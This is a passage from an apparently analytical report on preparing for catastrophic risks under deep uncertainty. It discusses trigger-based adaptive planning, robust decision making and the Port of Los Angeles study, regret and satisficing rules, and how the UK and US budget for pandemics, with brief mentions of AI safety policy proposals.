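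Liski and Salanié suggest that this could explain why Sweden kept its Covid-19 restrictions mild while Finland and Norway, which had similar health systems and values, acted early and strictly. Sweden's state epidemiologist thought the virus was essentially impossible to contain. This after-the-fact interpretation shows only that such beliefs could have produced the different policies. The countries may also have differed in how much damage they thought a lockdown would prevent, which matters just as much in the model.

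The ministry's capability does reduce the damage, so a larger legacy is usually a reason to build it. If the event were already on its way, with a delay averaging five years, the capability would be worth about 283, compared with 172 under the pooled distribution. If the delay averaged one year, it would be worth almost nothing. The ministry's other plan, waiting for a sign, works badly here because a catastrophe that starts invisibly gives no sign when one would be most useful.

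### Plans tied to observable signs

Other dangers appear gradually, so planners can agree in advance on triggers, which are observable signs that start the next step of a plan. The most developed method for choosing triggers comes from Dutch water management. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, start by asking under what conditions each possible measure would stop being good enough. A dike might be high enough for up to half a metre of sea-level rise, for example. They call this limit a tipping point. Because the limit is a water level, it stays the same whichever forecast is right, and only the date when the sea will reach it is in dispute.

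The planners then draw a map like a metro map, in which each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point and the stations show where one can change to another measure. Some early choices leave many later options open and others leave none. The planners use the map to choose a preferred route, and they also choose which signs to monitor and what value of each sign should start the next step. Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the supply of fresh water from the IJsselmeer, the largest lake in the Netherlands.

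The difficult part is setting the trigger, because building takes time. Suppose that a barrier works until the sea has risen 60 centimetres, and that a replacement takes 30 years. If the sea rises 6 millimetres a year, it will rise 18 centimetres during the construction, so work must start when the rise reaches 42 centimetres. If it rises 12 millimetres a year, work must start at 24 centimetres. The general rule is

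trigger level = limit − (yearly rise × lead time)

Planners who disagree about the sea level in 2100 can still agree on this rule, because they only need to estimate the rate of rise over the next 30 years. That is easier than forecasting the rest of the century.

The best-known plan of this kind protects London. After a flood in 1953 killed 307 people in England, the government decided to build a barrier across the Thames, but it didn't come into use until 1982. The Environment Agency, which manages England's flood defences, published its *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* in 2012. The plan assumes about 90 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100, and the planners checked that they could adapt it to as much as 2.7 metres. They listed several options for the barrier's future, including improving it and building a new one further downstream, and set a deadline for choosing one.

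The plan has ten indicators, including the sea level, the height of storm surges, the flow of the river, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes. The agency checks them about every five years and reviews the whole plan about every ten. The agency brings the steps forward if the sea rises faster than expected and can delay them if it rises more slowly. In the first decades, the plan mostly consists of maintaining and raising existing walls, which is useful under every forecast.

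The 2012 plan scheduled the choice of option for about 2050, so that the new or improved barrier could be ready by about 2070. In its 2023 update, the agency kept 2070 but moved the choice forward to 2040, which leaves 30 years instead of 20 to design, pay for and build the barrier. It also moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. These are large changes within little more than a decade, given how slow and well measured sea-level rise is. But nobody had to abandon a half-built project, because the plan had not yet committed anyone to a particular barrier.

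### What a trigger needs

The Thames plan works because the sea rises slowly and rarely falls back for long, and because tide gauges measure it well. A sign that lacks these qualities may still be useful, but only if it appears before the event by more than the lead time and its false alarms cost little enough that the ministry can afford to act on it.

The ministry's lead time is four years, so a sign that appears two years before the event is currently useless to it. If the ministry builds stage one now, the remaining lead time falls to one year and the same sign becomes useful. This reason for building stage one doesn't depend on learning the true arrival rate. The lead time also includes the time needed to notice the sign, debate it and approve the money. If the legislature needs a year to approve the 90 for stage two, the remaining lead time is two years. A trigger is therefore worth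 more if its money is approved in advance.

Suppose stage one is finished and can be kept indefinitely at no cost. When an alarm sounds, the ministry pays 90 for stage two. If the event follows a year later, the capability averts a loss of 1,000, which is worth 970 at the time of the alarm. The ministry should act if the alarm has more than about a 9% chance of being right. Acting is therefore worthwhile even if there are roughly nine false alarms for each true one and each false alarm wastes the full 90.

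A limit of nine false alarms per true one allows few false alarms when the event is rare, because true alarms are rare too. If half of events give a warning and the 0.5% expert is right, a true alarm comes about once in 400 years, so the ministry can afford a false one only about once in 40 years. If the 3% expert is right, it can afford one about every seven years. Warning signs for rare events therefore need to produce false alarms much less often than signs for common ones. Politics probably makes the limit stricter still, since a minister who has paid for two false alarms may be unwilling to pay for a third, even if the arithmetic supports it.

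False alarms cost less if the first alarm starts only something small. In the Thames plan, reaching a decision point starts studies, designs and consultation, and the expensive construction comes years later. A ministry could similarly release money for training and supplier contracts after a weak sign, and release the 90 after a stronger one.

### Events without a warning

Many events give no usable warning, which weakens the case for a plan of this kind. Suppose the ministry builds stage one, then builds stage two only if a sign appears at least a year before the event, and there are no false alarms. If every event gives such a sign, the plan is worth 285 on average across the three experts, compared with 172 for building everything at once, because the ministry pays for stage two and its upkeep only when it needs them. If no event gives a sign, the plan loses 10. The two plans are equally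 good if about 62% of events give a sign. False alarms would raise that percentage.

The answer also depends on which expert is right. If the 0.5% expert is right, building everything at once loses 91, while the plan with a trigger gains about 46 even if only half of events give a warning. If the 10% expert is right, the ministry should build everything at once, unless about nine in ten events give a warning. Triggers are most useful for events that are harmful enough to prepare for but too unlikely to justify a full capability.

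Whether 62% is realistic depends on the danger. Forecasters can see some solar storms coming hours or days ahead, which is enough time to change how a power grid operates but not to build a spare transformer. With pandemics, the first sign may be the outbreak itself. For AI, the AI Futures Project's new dates imply an average wait of about two years, half the ministry's lead time. A warning that short may still help a funder who has money ready to spend, as in Cook and Corlouer's model, but it doesn't help anyone who still has to train staff.

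The absence of warning signs can also mislead, because ministers tend to treat it as evidence that the danger has receded. It is good evidence for sea level, which can't rise half a metre without the gauges showing it, but almost no evidence for an event that usually comes without warning. If half of events give a year's warning and the pooled rate is 4.5% a year, seeing no sign lowers the chance of an event in the coming year only to about 2.3%. That is still more than twice the rate at which the ministry's capability becomes worth building.

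A ministry that expects no warning can still separate the slow parts of its preparation from the quick ones. Training doctors takes years, while buying beds takes weeks, so it can train the doctors now and buy the beds later. If any remaining part would take longer than any plausible warning, the ministry has to decide on it from the event's arrival rate alone, which experts still dispute.

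## Robust decision making

Most planners start with a forecast and then look for the plan that does best if the forecast is right. A ministry whose experts disagree by a factor of twenty either cannot settle on a forecast or has to pool the experts' probabilities, which some analysts refuse to do. In robust decision making, which Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND around the turn of the century, analysts start with a plan, look for the conditions in which it fails, and only then ask how likely those conditions are. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that searching for predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, on problems like climate change.

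The method aims for a robust strategy, a plan that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, though it may not be the best in any of them.

### Testing the plan first

A typical analysis goes through five steps:

1. The analysts and the people responsible for the decision agree on the goals, the possible plans, the uncertain inputs and a model that connects them.
2. A computer runs a plan through the model hundreds or thousands of times, with a different combination of the uncertain inputs each time. Each combination counts as one future.
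3. An algorithm searches the results for the few conditions that best separate the futures in which the plan fails from the rest. Lempert and his colleagues call this scenario discovery.
4. The analysts change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again.
5. Once they can't easily improve the plan any further, they ask whether the remaining bad conditions are likely enough to justify choosing something else.

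The analysts chose the futures in step two to cover the possibilities, not to match the odds, so a plan that fails in 300 of 1,000 futures doesn't necessarily have a 30% chance of failing.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) illustrates the method with an early study in which David Robalino and Lempert examined whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise clean technology. Robalino and Lempert modelled many energy users who choose between technologies and learn about them by using them. They picked 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent all the plausible ones. For each combination, they measured every policy's regret, which is how much worse it did than the best policy for that future. Combining the tax with subsidies did better if serious climate damage and obstacles to the spread of new technology were both at least moderately likely. Someone can still prefer the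 tax alone, but the analysis shows what they have to believe to do so.

### The Port of Los Angeles

*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (Sriver, Lempert and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to a decision much like the ministry's. High-voltage cables run under the floors of the Port of Los Angeles's twenty container terminals, in conduits 2.8 metres above average sea level. The highest reading in a century of tide records was about 1.5 metres above average, so the terminals look safe today. But ice sheets could melt much faster than they do now, and hardening a terminal (by moving the cables or raising the structure) costs far less during a major upgrade than at any other time. The port therefore had to decide whether to pay extra for hardening at the next upgrade, which the researchers assumed would happen in 2020.

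Sriver and colleagues assumed that hardening would add 1% to the cost of the upgrade. If the port doesn't harden and floods become too frequent, it has to upgrade again early and throws away what is left of the terminal's value. As a share of the upgrade's cost, that loss is

loss = (1 − τ/L) × e^(−0.05τ)

where τ is the number of years until flooding becomes too frequent, L is the terminal's lifetime in years, and 0.05 is the discount rate. If an 80-year terminal has to go after 40 years, the port loses half its value, which counts as about 7% of the upgrade's cost in today's money, so spending 1% on hardening would have been a bargain. If a 100-year terminal has to go after 70 years, the loss is only 0.9%, and hardening would not quite have paid for itself.

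The analysts sorted the uncertain inputs into those they could describe with a single probability distribution and those they considered deeply uncertain.

| Input | How they treated it | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise from well-understood causes, such as warming water | One probability distribution, fitted to past sea levels | Roughly half a metre by 2100 |
| Extra rise from faster loss of ice | Deeply uncertain | 0 to 30 mm a year |
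| Year in which the extra rise starts | Deeply uncertain | 2010 to 2100 |
| How widely hourly sea levels vary around the yearly average | Deeply uncertain | Today's spread to 10% wider |
| Lifetime of the terminal | Deeply uncertain | 30 to 100 years |
| Yearly chance of flooding that the port would tolerate | Deeply uncertain | 5% to 50% |

The analysis used 500 combinations of the five deeply uncertain inputs, spread evenly over their ranges. For each combination, it averaged the savings from hardening over 700 equally likely versions of the well-understood rise. The calculation took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop.

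Hardening failed the cost-benefit test in 327 of the 500 futures and passed in 173. In a few it saved up to twenty times what it cost. The search for a pattern produced three conditions, which together describe when hardening is likely to pay:

- The extra rise comes early and fast. It has to be at least 14 mm a year if it starts in 2010, plus 0.3 mm for every year it starts later, so 23 mm a year if it starts in 2040.
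- The terminal lasts at least 50 years.
- Hourly sea levels vary at least 3% more widely than they do now.

All three conditions held in 113 futures, and hardening passed in 109 of them. It also passed in 64 other futures, so the conditions are a good but incomplete summary of when it passes. The chance of flooding that the port would tolerate barely mattered, which was useful to know because the port had never had a serious flood and had little basis for choosing a number.

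Sriver and colleagues used probabilities only at this stage. They compared the average saving when the three conditions hold with the average loss when they don't, and found that the port should harden if it thinks the conditions have at least a 7% chance of occurring together. The true threshold is probably higher, because this calculation gives the futures with very large savings as much weight as the rest.

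The first condition implies a rise of about two metres by 2100, at the high end of published projections. Two sources, a study of how fast glaciers can physically move and California's official guidance, gave odds of 14% and 16%. The analysts widened both to allow for local differences. To reach 7% overall, the other two conditions would need a 44% to 50% chance of both being true, or roughly two in three each. That seems too high. The port built its first container terminals in the 1960s and had to overhaul them in the 1980s, so a 50-year lifetime would be new for the port. Several studies have also found no sign that hourly sea levels are varying more widely around a rising average. Sriver and colleagues concluded that the port could reasonably decide not to harden, even if hardening cost only 1% as much as the upgrade. They multiplied the odds of the three conditions as if they were independent,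 which is reasonable for the terminal's lifetime but less so for ice and storms, since warming may affect both.

In the first version of the study, *Characterizing Uncertain Sea Level Rise Projections to Support Investment Decisions*, Lempert, Sriver and Keller (2012) examined four of the port's facilities, which sit at different heights, and found that hardening deserved serious thought at only one. At the other three, hardening would have to cost 5 to 250 times less than current estimates to merit consideration.

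### The same decision with probabilities throughout

Sriver and colleagues also analysed the port's decision in the conventional way. They gave nearly every input a probability distribution, counted the two sea-level projections as equally likely, and calculated the results separately for each possible terminal lifetime. The chance that hardening would pay for itself was below 1% for lifetimes up to about 50 years and peaked at 16% for a lifetime of 100 years. The recommendation was again not to harden.

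Like the UK's stockpile of flu drugs, hardening can be worth its cost even if it is unlikely to pay off, because it is cheap and sometimes saves many times what it costs. In the first analysis, a 7% chance of the right conditions was enough to justify it. For a port that was sure its terminals would last a century, the decision might therefore be closer than a low chance suggests, although few ports could be sure of that.

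Even if both methods give the same advice, Sriver and colleagues argue that the extra work is useful because it shows the port what its decision depends on. The decision depends heavily on ice and storms, which scientists know little about. Using a single distribution hides this because it treats a guess about ice sheets like a measurement of past sea levels. They also point out that treating a well-understood input as deeply uncertain wastes some computing time, while the opposite mistake can produce a plan that fails when a guess turns out wrong.

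This is a reasonable defence, but the port study can't show that the method leads to better decisions, because the decision was the same. A conventional analyst can also find out which inputs matter most by varying them one at a time, as the studies of flu drugs did. Sriver and colleagues say that the conventional method is quicker when people trust the probabilities. Their model was also simplified. For example, it used global sea levels instead of local ones and made the ice loss speed up suddenly instead of gradually.

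### The ministry's plan under test

The ministry can run the same kind of test on its plan to build the capability. Its experts disagree only about the arrival rate, but the test should also vary assumptions that everyone shares. The most obvious is that a finished capability would save 1,000, since nobody has ever used one.

| Loss that the capability averts | Lowest arrival rate at which building pays |
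|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9% a year |
| 500 | 2.1% a year |
| 250 | 6.1% a year |

If the capability works half as well as the ministry hopes, the three experts divide as before, two in favour of building and one against. If it works a quarter as well, only the 10% expert would still build. The ministry might therefore learn more from a field exercise, which could show how well the capability works, than from a fourth opinion about the date.

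If the figure of 1,000 is right, the plan fails only when the arrival rate is very low. The table shows the regret of each plan under each expert's rate. The last two rows come from the earlier case in which new evidence reveals the true rate in year three.

| Plan | True rate 10% | True rate 3% | True rate 0.5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build both stages | 0 | 0 | 91 | 91 |
| Never build | 364 | 243 | 0 | 364 |
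| Do nothing until year three, then decide | 117 | 40 | 0 | 117 |
| Build stage one, then decide | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The minister now has to judge how likely each expert is to be right, which is much easier than judging when the event will happen. Suppose for now that no new evidence is coming, so the choice is between building and never building. As in the pooled calculation, never building is better only if the minister is at least about 77% sure that the 0.5% expert is right, with the remaining confidence split equally between the other two. The threshold depends only slightly on that split, falling to 73% if the rest all goes to the 3% expert and rising to 80% if it all goes to the 10% expert. Officials who disagree about the arrival rate may well agree that no expert deserves that much confidence.

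If evidence is coming, splitting the project into stages raises the 77% to about 97%. The method's fourth step calls for this kind of revision.

All of these percentages are probabilities that a conventional analyst could also have calculated. The main difference is that with pooling, the minister must give each expert a weight before getting any answer, while with robust decision making, the minister only has to say which side of a threshold their view falls on.

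### Choosing with no probabilities at all

Some decision rules go further and use no probabilities at all. The best known, proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. In the ministry's original choice, this rule favors building, because its largest regret is 91, compared with 364 for the alternative.

The rule's weakness is that a far-fetched future counts as much as a likely one. If the ministry were 95% sure that the 0.5% expert was right, building would lose 71 on average, but the rule would still favour it. Quiet years don't change the rule's result either. After 50 of them, the pooled calculation gives the 10% expert less than 1% of the weight, and building would lose about 14 on average. The rule would still favour building, because the 364 stays in the table until somebody removes that expert.

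The person who chooses which futures to include therefore has a lot of influence over the decision. Suppose the ministry drops the 10% expert as an alarmist and invites someone who thinks the event will never happen. If that person is right, building wastes 240, most of it on endless upkeep. The largest regrets are then nearly equal, at 240 for building and 243 for doing nothing. If the ministry only considers rates between 0.5% and 1%, doing nothing is clearly better, with a largest regret of 17 compared with 91 for building.

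The decision depends on the list of plans as well as the list of futures, and adding a plan that the ministry rejects can reverse it. Suppose other governments offer to buy insurance from the ministry, paying it 15 a year until the event and collecting 1,000 when it comes. Selling the insurance would earn 286 if the 0.5% expert is right and lose 250 or 654 if one of the others is. The largest regret of selling is about 1,000, so the ministry turns the offer down. But if the 0.5% expert is right, the ministry could have earned that 286, so the regret of building rises from 91 to 377. Doing nothing, whose largest regret is 364, becomes the better choice.

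Satisficing, a term the economist Herbert Simon popularized, means settling for a result that is good enough. In robust satisficing, the ministry sets a limit on what it is willing to lose and picks the plan that stays within that limit in the most futures. A useful measure here is the total cost of the event, which is the loss the capability could avert plus anything the ministry spends. In today's money, under the 10%, 3% and 0.5% rates, the total is 406, 257 and 234 if the ministry builds, and 769, 500 and 143 if it never builds.

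| Most the ministry is willing to lose | Rates at which building is acceptable | Rates at which never building is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | none | 0.5% |
| 300 | 3% and 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 450 | all three | 0.5% |
| 800 | all three | all three |

A strict limit favours doing nothing, a moderate one favours building, and a generous one doesn't distinguish between the plans. The ministry needs to base its limit on something other than the plan it prefers, such as the largest loss its government could absorb without borrowing.

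Again the result depends on which experts are consulted. With a limit of 300, every extra expert whose rate is between about 1.3% and 5% adds a future in which only building is acceptable. With a limit of 200, extra sceptics can only strengthen the case for doing nothing. In the discussion under *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a supporter of these methods accepted that choosing the scenarios can be arbitrary and that extremely unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive, but thought there were better ways to select scenarios than hand-waving. The port study's analysts used one such way, making each range wide enough to include futures in which hardening paid and futures in which it didn't, and considering the odds only in the final step.

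### The philosophers' dispute

Bayesians hold that people should always act on their degrees of belief, however shaky. The philosopher John Broome applies this view to climate change. He accepts that the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities, but his advice, as quoted by Mogensen and Thorstad, is still to "do your best with probabilities and values" and choose the plan with the highest expected value. On this view, the ministry's 50 quiet years and each expert's record are information, and a rule that ignores them will sometimes lead to a plan that the ministry's own evidence shows is bad.

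Defenders of robust decision making accept part of this. Lempert and his colleagues agree that one should look for the optimal plan when the risks are well defined. They worry that when the risks are not well defined, the best plan under one best guess may be a disaster under another that fits the evidence equally well. Expert confidence is poor protection, as the Federal Reserve's survey of growth forecasts showed. They can also reply that their method does use probabilities, but later and in a form that people with different beliefs can discuss. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, also sees a political benefit. He thinks that working out solutions with those affected can restore communication between experts, decision makers and the public.

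These replies defend the method well, but they do less to support robust satisficing as a rule for choosing. Mogensen and Thorstad assess the rule directly. One version takes a set of probability distributions, one for each view the evidence allows, and picks the plan whose expected result is good enough under the most of them. The views of the ministry's three experts make up such a set, since each arrival rate gives a distribution over dates.

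Philosophers have proposed other rules for sets of distributions like this one, and Mogensen and Thorstad find that most of them give too much weight to a few distributions. One rule permits any plan that is best under at least one distribution, which would let the ministry either build or do nothing. Another permits only a plan that is best under every distribution, which rules out both. A third compares plans only by their worst expected results, so the choice depends on the most pessimistic distribution. Robust satisficing seems to improve on these rules because it takes the whole set into account.

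But using the whole set means counting the members under which each plan is best, and this brings back the Bayesian objection. If the set contains every way of dividing the ministry's confidence among its three experts, it has infinitely many members, and "most of them" has no meaning until someone specifies how to measure the size of a group. Martin Starr, an operations researcher whose work in the 1960s inspired robust satisficing, gave every division equal weight and chose the plan that was best under the largest share. For the ministry, building is best under about 95% of the divisions. But giving every division equal weight is itself assigning probabilities. Savage pointed out that someone who has probabilities over probabilities can average them into a single ordinary probability. Here the average gives each expert a third of the weight and produces the pooled arrival rate of 4.5% again,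 which the method was supposed to do without.

Mogensen and Thorstad think the rule's supporters may have a reply. On a view they take from the philosopher James Joyce, weak evidence calls for a vague opinion, which is represented by the whole set of distributions, and no single member of the set is correct. Measuring part of the set would then not give the probability that the correct distribution lies in that part. They aren't sure how persuasive this reply is, because researchers in the field often call probabilities "unknown", which implies that a correct one exists. The reply also fails if the method counts futures instead of distributions, because exactly one future will happen. This second problem applies to any dispute about a date. The ministry's event will arrive on one date or never, so a ministry that counts the dates for which its plan would work is in effect treating those dates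 as equally likely.

Lempert and his colleagues have written that only tests can show whether robust decision making improves decisions. But those decisions play out over decades, and the studies so far look at how people use the tools and what they think of them, rather than at how the decisions turn out. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the case for the rule has to rest mostly on whether it makes sense in principle.

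### Good enough or best

The dispute over counting also leaves open why the ministry should count the distributions under which a plan is good enough, when Starr counted those under which it is best. Mogensen and Thorstad answer with an analogy to elections, treating each distribution as a voter.

Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer the tax alone. If everyone votes for a favourite, the combined policy wins. But if it is replaced by two versions, one with a more generous subsidy, and its supporters split evenly, each version gets 30% and the tax alone wins with 40%, although nobody has changed their mind. Under approval voting, where people vote for every option they find acceptable, most supporters of one version would accept the other too, and one of the two would probably still win. Robust satisficing works like approval voting. Any government plan can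 be divided into dozens of slightly different versions, so a rule whose result depends on how plans are divided would be easy to manipulate and could also go wrong by accident.

This protection works only if "good enough" means a fixed standard. Researchers who use robust decision making usually define it by regret, which changes when someone adds an option, as the ministry's insurance offer showed. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in the working version of *Tough enough?*, therefore recommend a fixed limit. Lempert and his colleagues had defended regret by arguing that officials want choices that won't look foolish later compared with the alternatives, which is probably true. But Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a catastrophe is bad however little anyone could have done about it. If the Earth became uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have a regret of zero.

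A drawback of a fixed limit, as the ministry's table showed, is that the answer can change when the limit moves from 200 to 300. Mogensen and Thorstad also admit that showing approval voting to be better than voting for a favourite doesn't show that it is better than every other voting system, including those that need no limit. They call this the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing.

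A ministry is probably safest using these rules as a check. If the pooled average, the rule that minimises the largest regret and a sensible fixed limit all favour building, as they do here, the minister doesn't need to decide which rule is right. If they disagree, the decision depends on the weight given to an extreme expert or on the choice of limit, and the discussion should focus on those.

### Attempts to use the method on AI

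Robust decision making seems well suited to AI policy, because experts disagree about the dates, the dangers and what would help. So far its influence there has mostly been limited to proposals. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) starts from deep uncertainty and recommends that regulators have the means to act early and at scale, change the rules quickly as conditions change, and set risk limits that suit systems whose parts interact unpredictably. These aims are sensible, but they don't give regulators a way to choose between two policies.

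The most direct attempt is *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026). The leading AI companies publish safety policies that specify which abilities in a model would trigger stricter safeguards. Mengesha argues that these policies focus almost entirely on prevention and barely address what happens if it fails. Mengesha's proposed remedy borrows the idea that people who can't agree on probabilities can still tell each other what they would do. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory. AI companies, cloud providers, power grid operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Reviewers would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

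Mengesha draws on laboratory games about climate change, in which players who don't know how much pollution will cause a catastrophe tend to stop contributing to prevention, even though they all want to avoid it. Part of the reason is that players don't know how the others will respond, and a registry of published triggers could partly fix this. Companies have reasons to resist a registry, because a published trigger limits their freedom when competition gets tough, and they would bear the cost of keeping staff and equipment on standby while everyone shared the benefit. Mengesha suggests making them post bonds that they lose if they fail to act when a trigger is met. The proposal includes no model runs, so nobody has yet tested whether such a registry would work across many possible futures.

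RAND, where the method began, has published work on AI that is similar in spirit but uses different tools. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race to AGI or slowing it down. They want measures that make sense whatever course AGI takes and that leave later leaders as many options as possible. For *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other specialists worked through a single scenario, the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to design. Exercises like these are good at finding weaknesses that no modeler would think of. But the main product of robust decision making is the boundary between the futures in which a plan works and those in which it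 fails, and one scenario can't show that boundary.

Robust decision making needs a model that people accept, which is missing here. The port's analysts had a short formula for flood damage that nobody seriously disputed. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, a journal article that compares methods for planning under deep uncertainty, lists this need as a general limit of the method. The method assumes that the parties largely agree on what system they are studying and which results matter, and changing the model halfway through can be expensive. The article also finds the method weak on irreversible decisions and on plans that change over time, where it recommends adding adaptive pathways like those used for the Thames.

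People disagree about how AI would cause harm as well as when. Analysts can partly address this by testing a plan against several rival models, as researchers have done for policies on ageing populations and home-grown terrorism. A government could also start with a narrower decision, such as how many emergency staff to train, where the costs are known and the main dispute is about the date. The ministry's problem is of this kind and needed only a one-line model.

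## How governments budget for pandemics

Pandemics are the closest real match for the ministry's invented event. They recur, nobody knows when the next one will start, and governments have paid to prepare for them for decades. Unlike the ministry, a real government can also accept the case for a capability, build it and then let it decay.

### How often severe pandemics come

Many people called Covid-19 a once-in-a-century event, which implies a 1% chance of such a pandemic each year. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues estimate that the chance of a pandemic at least as deadly is 2–3% a year, or one every 33 to 50 years on average. They simulated many possible outbreaks, accounting for how often viruses jump from animals to people, how people travel and how well governments respond, and calculated how often an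 outbreak of at least a given size would begin. In the simulations, respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, although the number varies enormously from one year to the next.

*Responding to Pandemic Risk*, by Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues, converts this into a chance of roughly 20% over the next decade. Pharos Global Health's *Guiding Investments in Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* gives at least an even chance of a major pandemic within 20 years, which implies an annual rate of at least about 3.5%.

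These estimates are higher than those governments had before Covid-19. A well-known earlier estimate for flu pandemics alone was an average of 720,000 deaths a year. Sharma and colleagues report that flu accounts for about twice the expected losses of new coronaviruses, so the new simulations imply about 1.7 million deaths a year from flu. Some of the increase comes from Madhav and colleagues' corrections for unreported deaths and population changes, rather than from the world becoming more dangerous.

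In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) measured the intensity of epidemics between 1600 and 1945 as deaths per year as a share of the world's population. Among the worst epidemics, the chance of exceeding a given intensity is roughly proportional to that intensity raised to the power −0.71, so an epidemic at least twice as intense is only about 40% less likely. They combined this pattern with the number of epidemics that began each year from 2000 to 2019, and estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu occurs once in 400 years and one as intense as Covid-19 once in 59 years.

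How often to expect a pandemic "like Covid-19" depends heavily on what counts as one. Lockdowns and other measures kept deaths down, and Marani and colleagues cite modelling that suggests some countries could otherwise have had eight times as many. An epidemic of that intensity would come once in 209 years. Their headline figure, a 38% chance of seeing such a pandemic in a lifetime, assumes the 209-year wait and a 100-year life. With the 59-year wait, the chance would be 82%. They also estimated that environmental change could triple the rate at which new diseases emerge, which would roughly triple the chance of extreme epidemics. The journal later published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), so a budget shouldn't rest on the exact numbers.

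Even so, the two methods give rates of 1.7% and 2–3% a year for a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19. These estimates differ by less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of twenty among the ministry's experts, and all are above the ministry's break-even rate of 0.9%. Disagreement about the date is therefore a weak explanation for small pandemic budgets.

### Britain's worst-case scenarios

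The UK government turns estimates like these into scores. Its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, covers dangers from floods to terrorist attacks. For each one, officials and outside experts describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible version of the event. They score its impact from 1 to 5 and place its likelihood in one of five bands. For accidents and natural hazards, the likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens within five years.

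| Likelihood band | Chance within five years | Equivalent arrival rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | below 0.04% a year |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 0.04% to 0.2% a year |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 0.2% to 1% a year |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 1% to 5.8% a year |
| 5 | above 25% | above 5.8% a year |

In the 2023 edition, officials put a pandemic in band 4 for likelihood and gave it the highest score for impact. In their scenario, half the population falls ill, about 1.3 million people need hospital treatment and up to 840,000 die.

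The bands are wide enough that experts with fairly different views can agree on one, which can be enough for a decision like the ministry's. The break-even rate for that decision lies almost on the line between bands 3 and 4, so anyone who accepts band 4 should build. A band is much less help in deciding how much to spend. Across band 4, the worst-case scenario implies an average of about 8,600 to 48,000 deaths a year, so a project that is good value at the top of the band may waste money at the bottom.

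The scores don't automatically lead to a budget either. Each risk has a lead department (the health department for pandemics), which has to win its money from the Treasury in periodic spending reviews.

The choice of scenario caused more trouble than the choice of band. In the 2017 edition, the worst case for pandemic flu was 750,000 deaths, while the worst case for any other new infectious disease was about 100. The government's pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was for flu. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The strategy concentrated on coping with illness and death and paid too little attention to stopping the spread, so Britain had no system ready for large-scale testing and tracing when a coronavirus arrived. The Inquiry recommended that officials assess a wider range of scenarios.

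A stress test like the one for the Port of Los Angeles would probably have exposed the weakness. If officials had tested the flu plan against diseases with different death rates, incubation times and routes of spread, it would have failed whenever the stockpiled drugs didn't work and slowing the spread was the only defence.

In March 2026, the UK government (2026) replaced the 2011 document with a strategy that covers five main routes by which diseases spread. Officials had already drafted a plan for respiratory diseases and intended to adapt it to the other four routes during the year. The government also told departments to work out the cost of their response plans in advance, so that ministers will know the cost of each option when a pandemic starts. It is putting about £1 billion into health protection during the current spending review period. The strategy runs to 2030, but funding beyond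 the current period depends on future reviews.

### America's list of threats

The United States starts with a list of threats and the products that would counter them. ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026) explains how several agencies draw up the list. ASPR, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, is the part of the US health department that prepares for emergencies. In outline, the procedure has four steps:

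1. The Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies judge which attacks are plausible, while health specialists judge where new diseases could emerge.
2. Officials consider how much harm each threat could do and choose the priorities. The list of deliberate threats has 17 entries, including anthrax and smallpox.
3. ASPR and its partner agencies decide which vaccines, drugs and tests the country needs, and how many of each.
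4. Public money takes each product from the laboratory to the warehouse.

In the United States, the National Institutes of Health pay for early research on medical products for pandemics. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which Congress created in 2006, then contracts with companies for late-stage development and manufacturing (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A fund called Project BioShield makes the first purchases, and the Strategic National Stockpile later takes over storing and replacing the product. Without this funding, companies would have little reason to develop a product such as a smallpox drug, because almost nobody would buy it in a normal year.

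The sums come from ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026). They are in millions of dollars and exclude staff costs that the 2027 request moves to another budget line.

| Program | Congress approved for 2026 | The President requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 944 | 654 |
| Project BioShield | 850 | 725 |
| Pandemic flu | 308 | 308 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 938 | 938 |

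The agencies estimate that they need much more. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), published in July, puts the total for 2025 to 2029 at $66.9 billion. For 2027, it puts the need for the first three programs in the table at $13.7 billion, about eight times what the President had requested for them. If spending stays flat, ASPR expects to fall $33.5 billion short over the five years. ASPR also says Congress has never provided enough to meet all the requirements.

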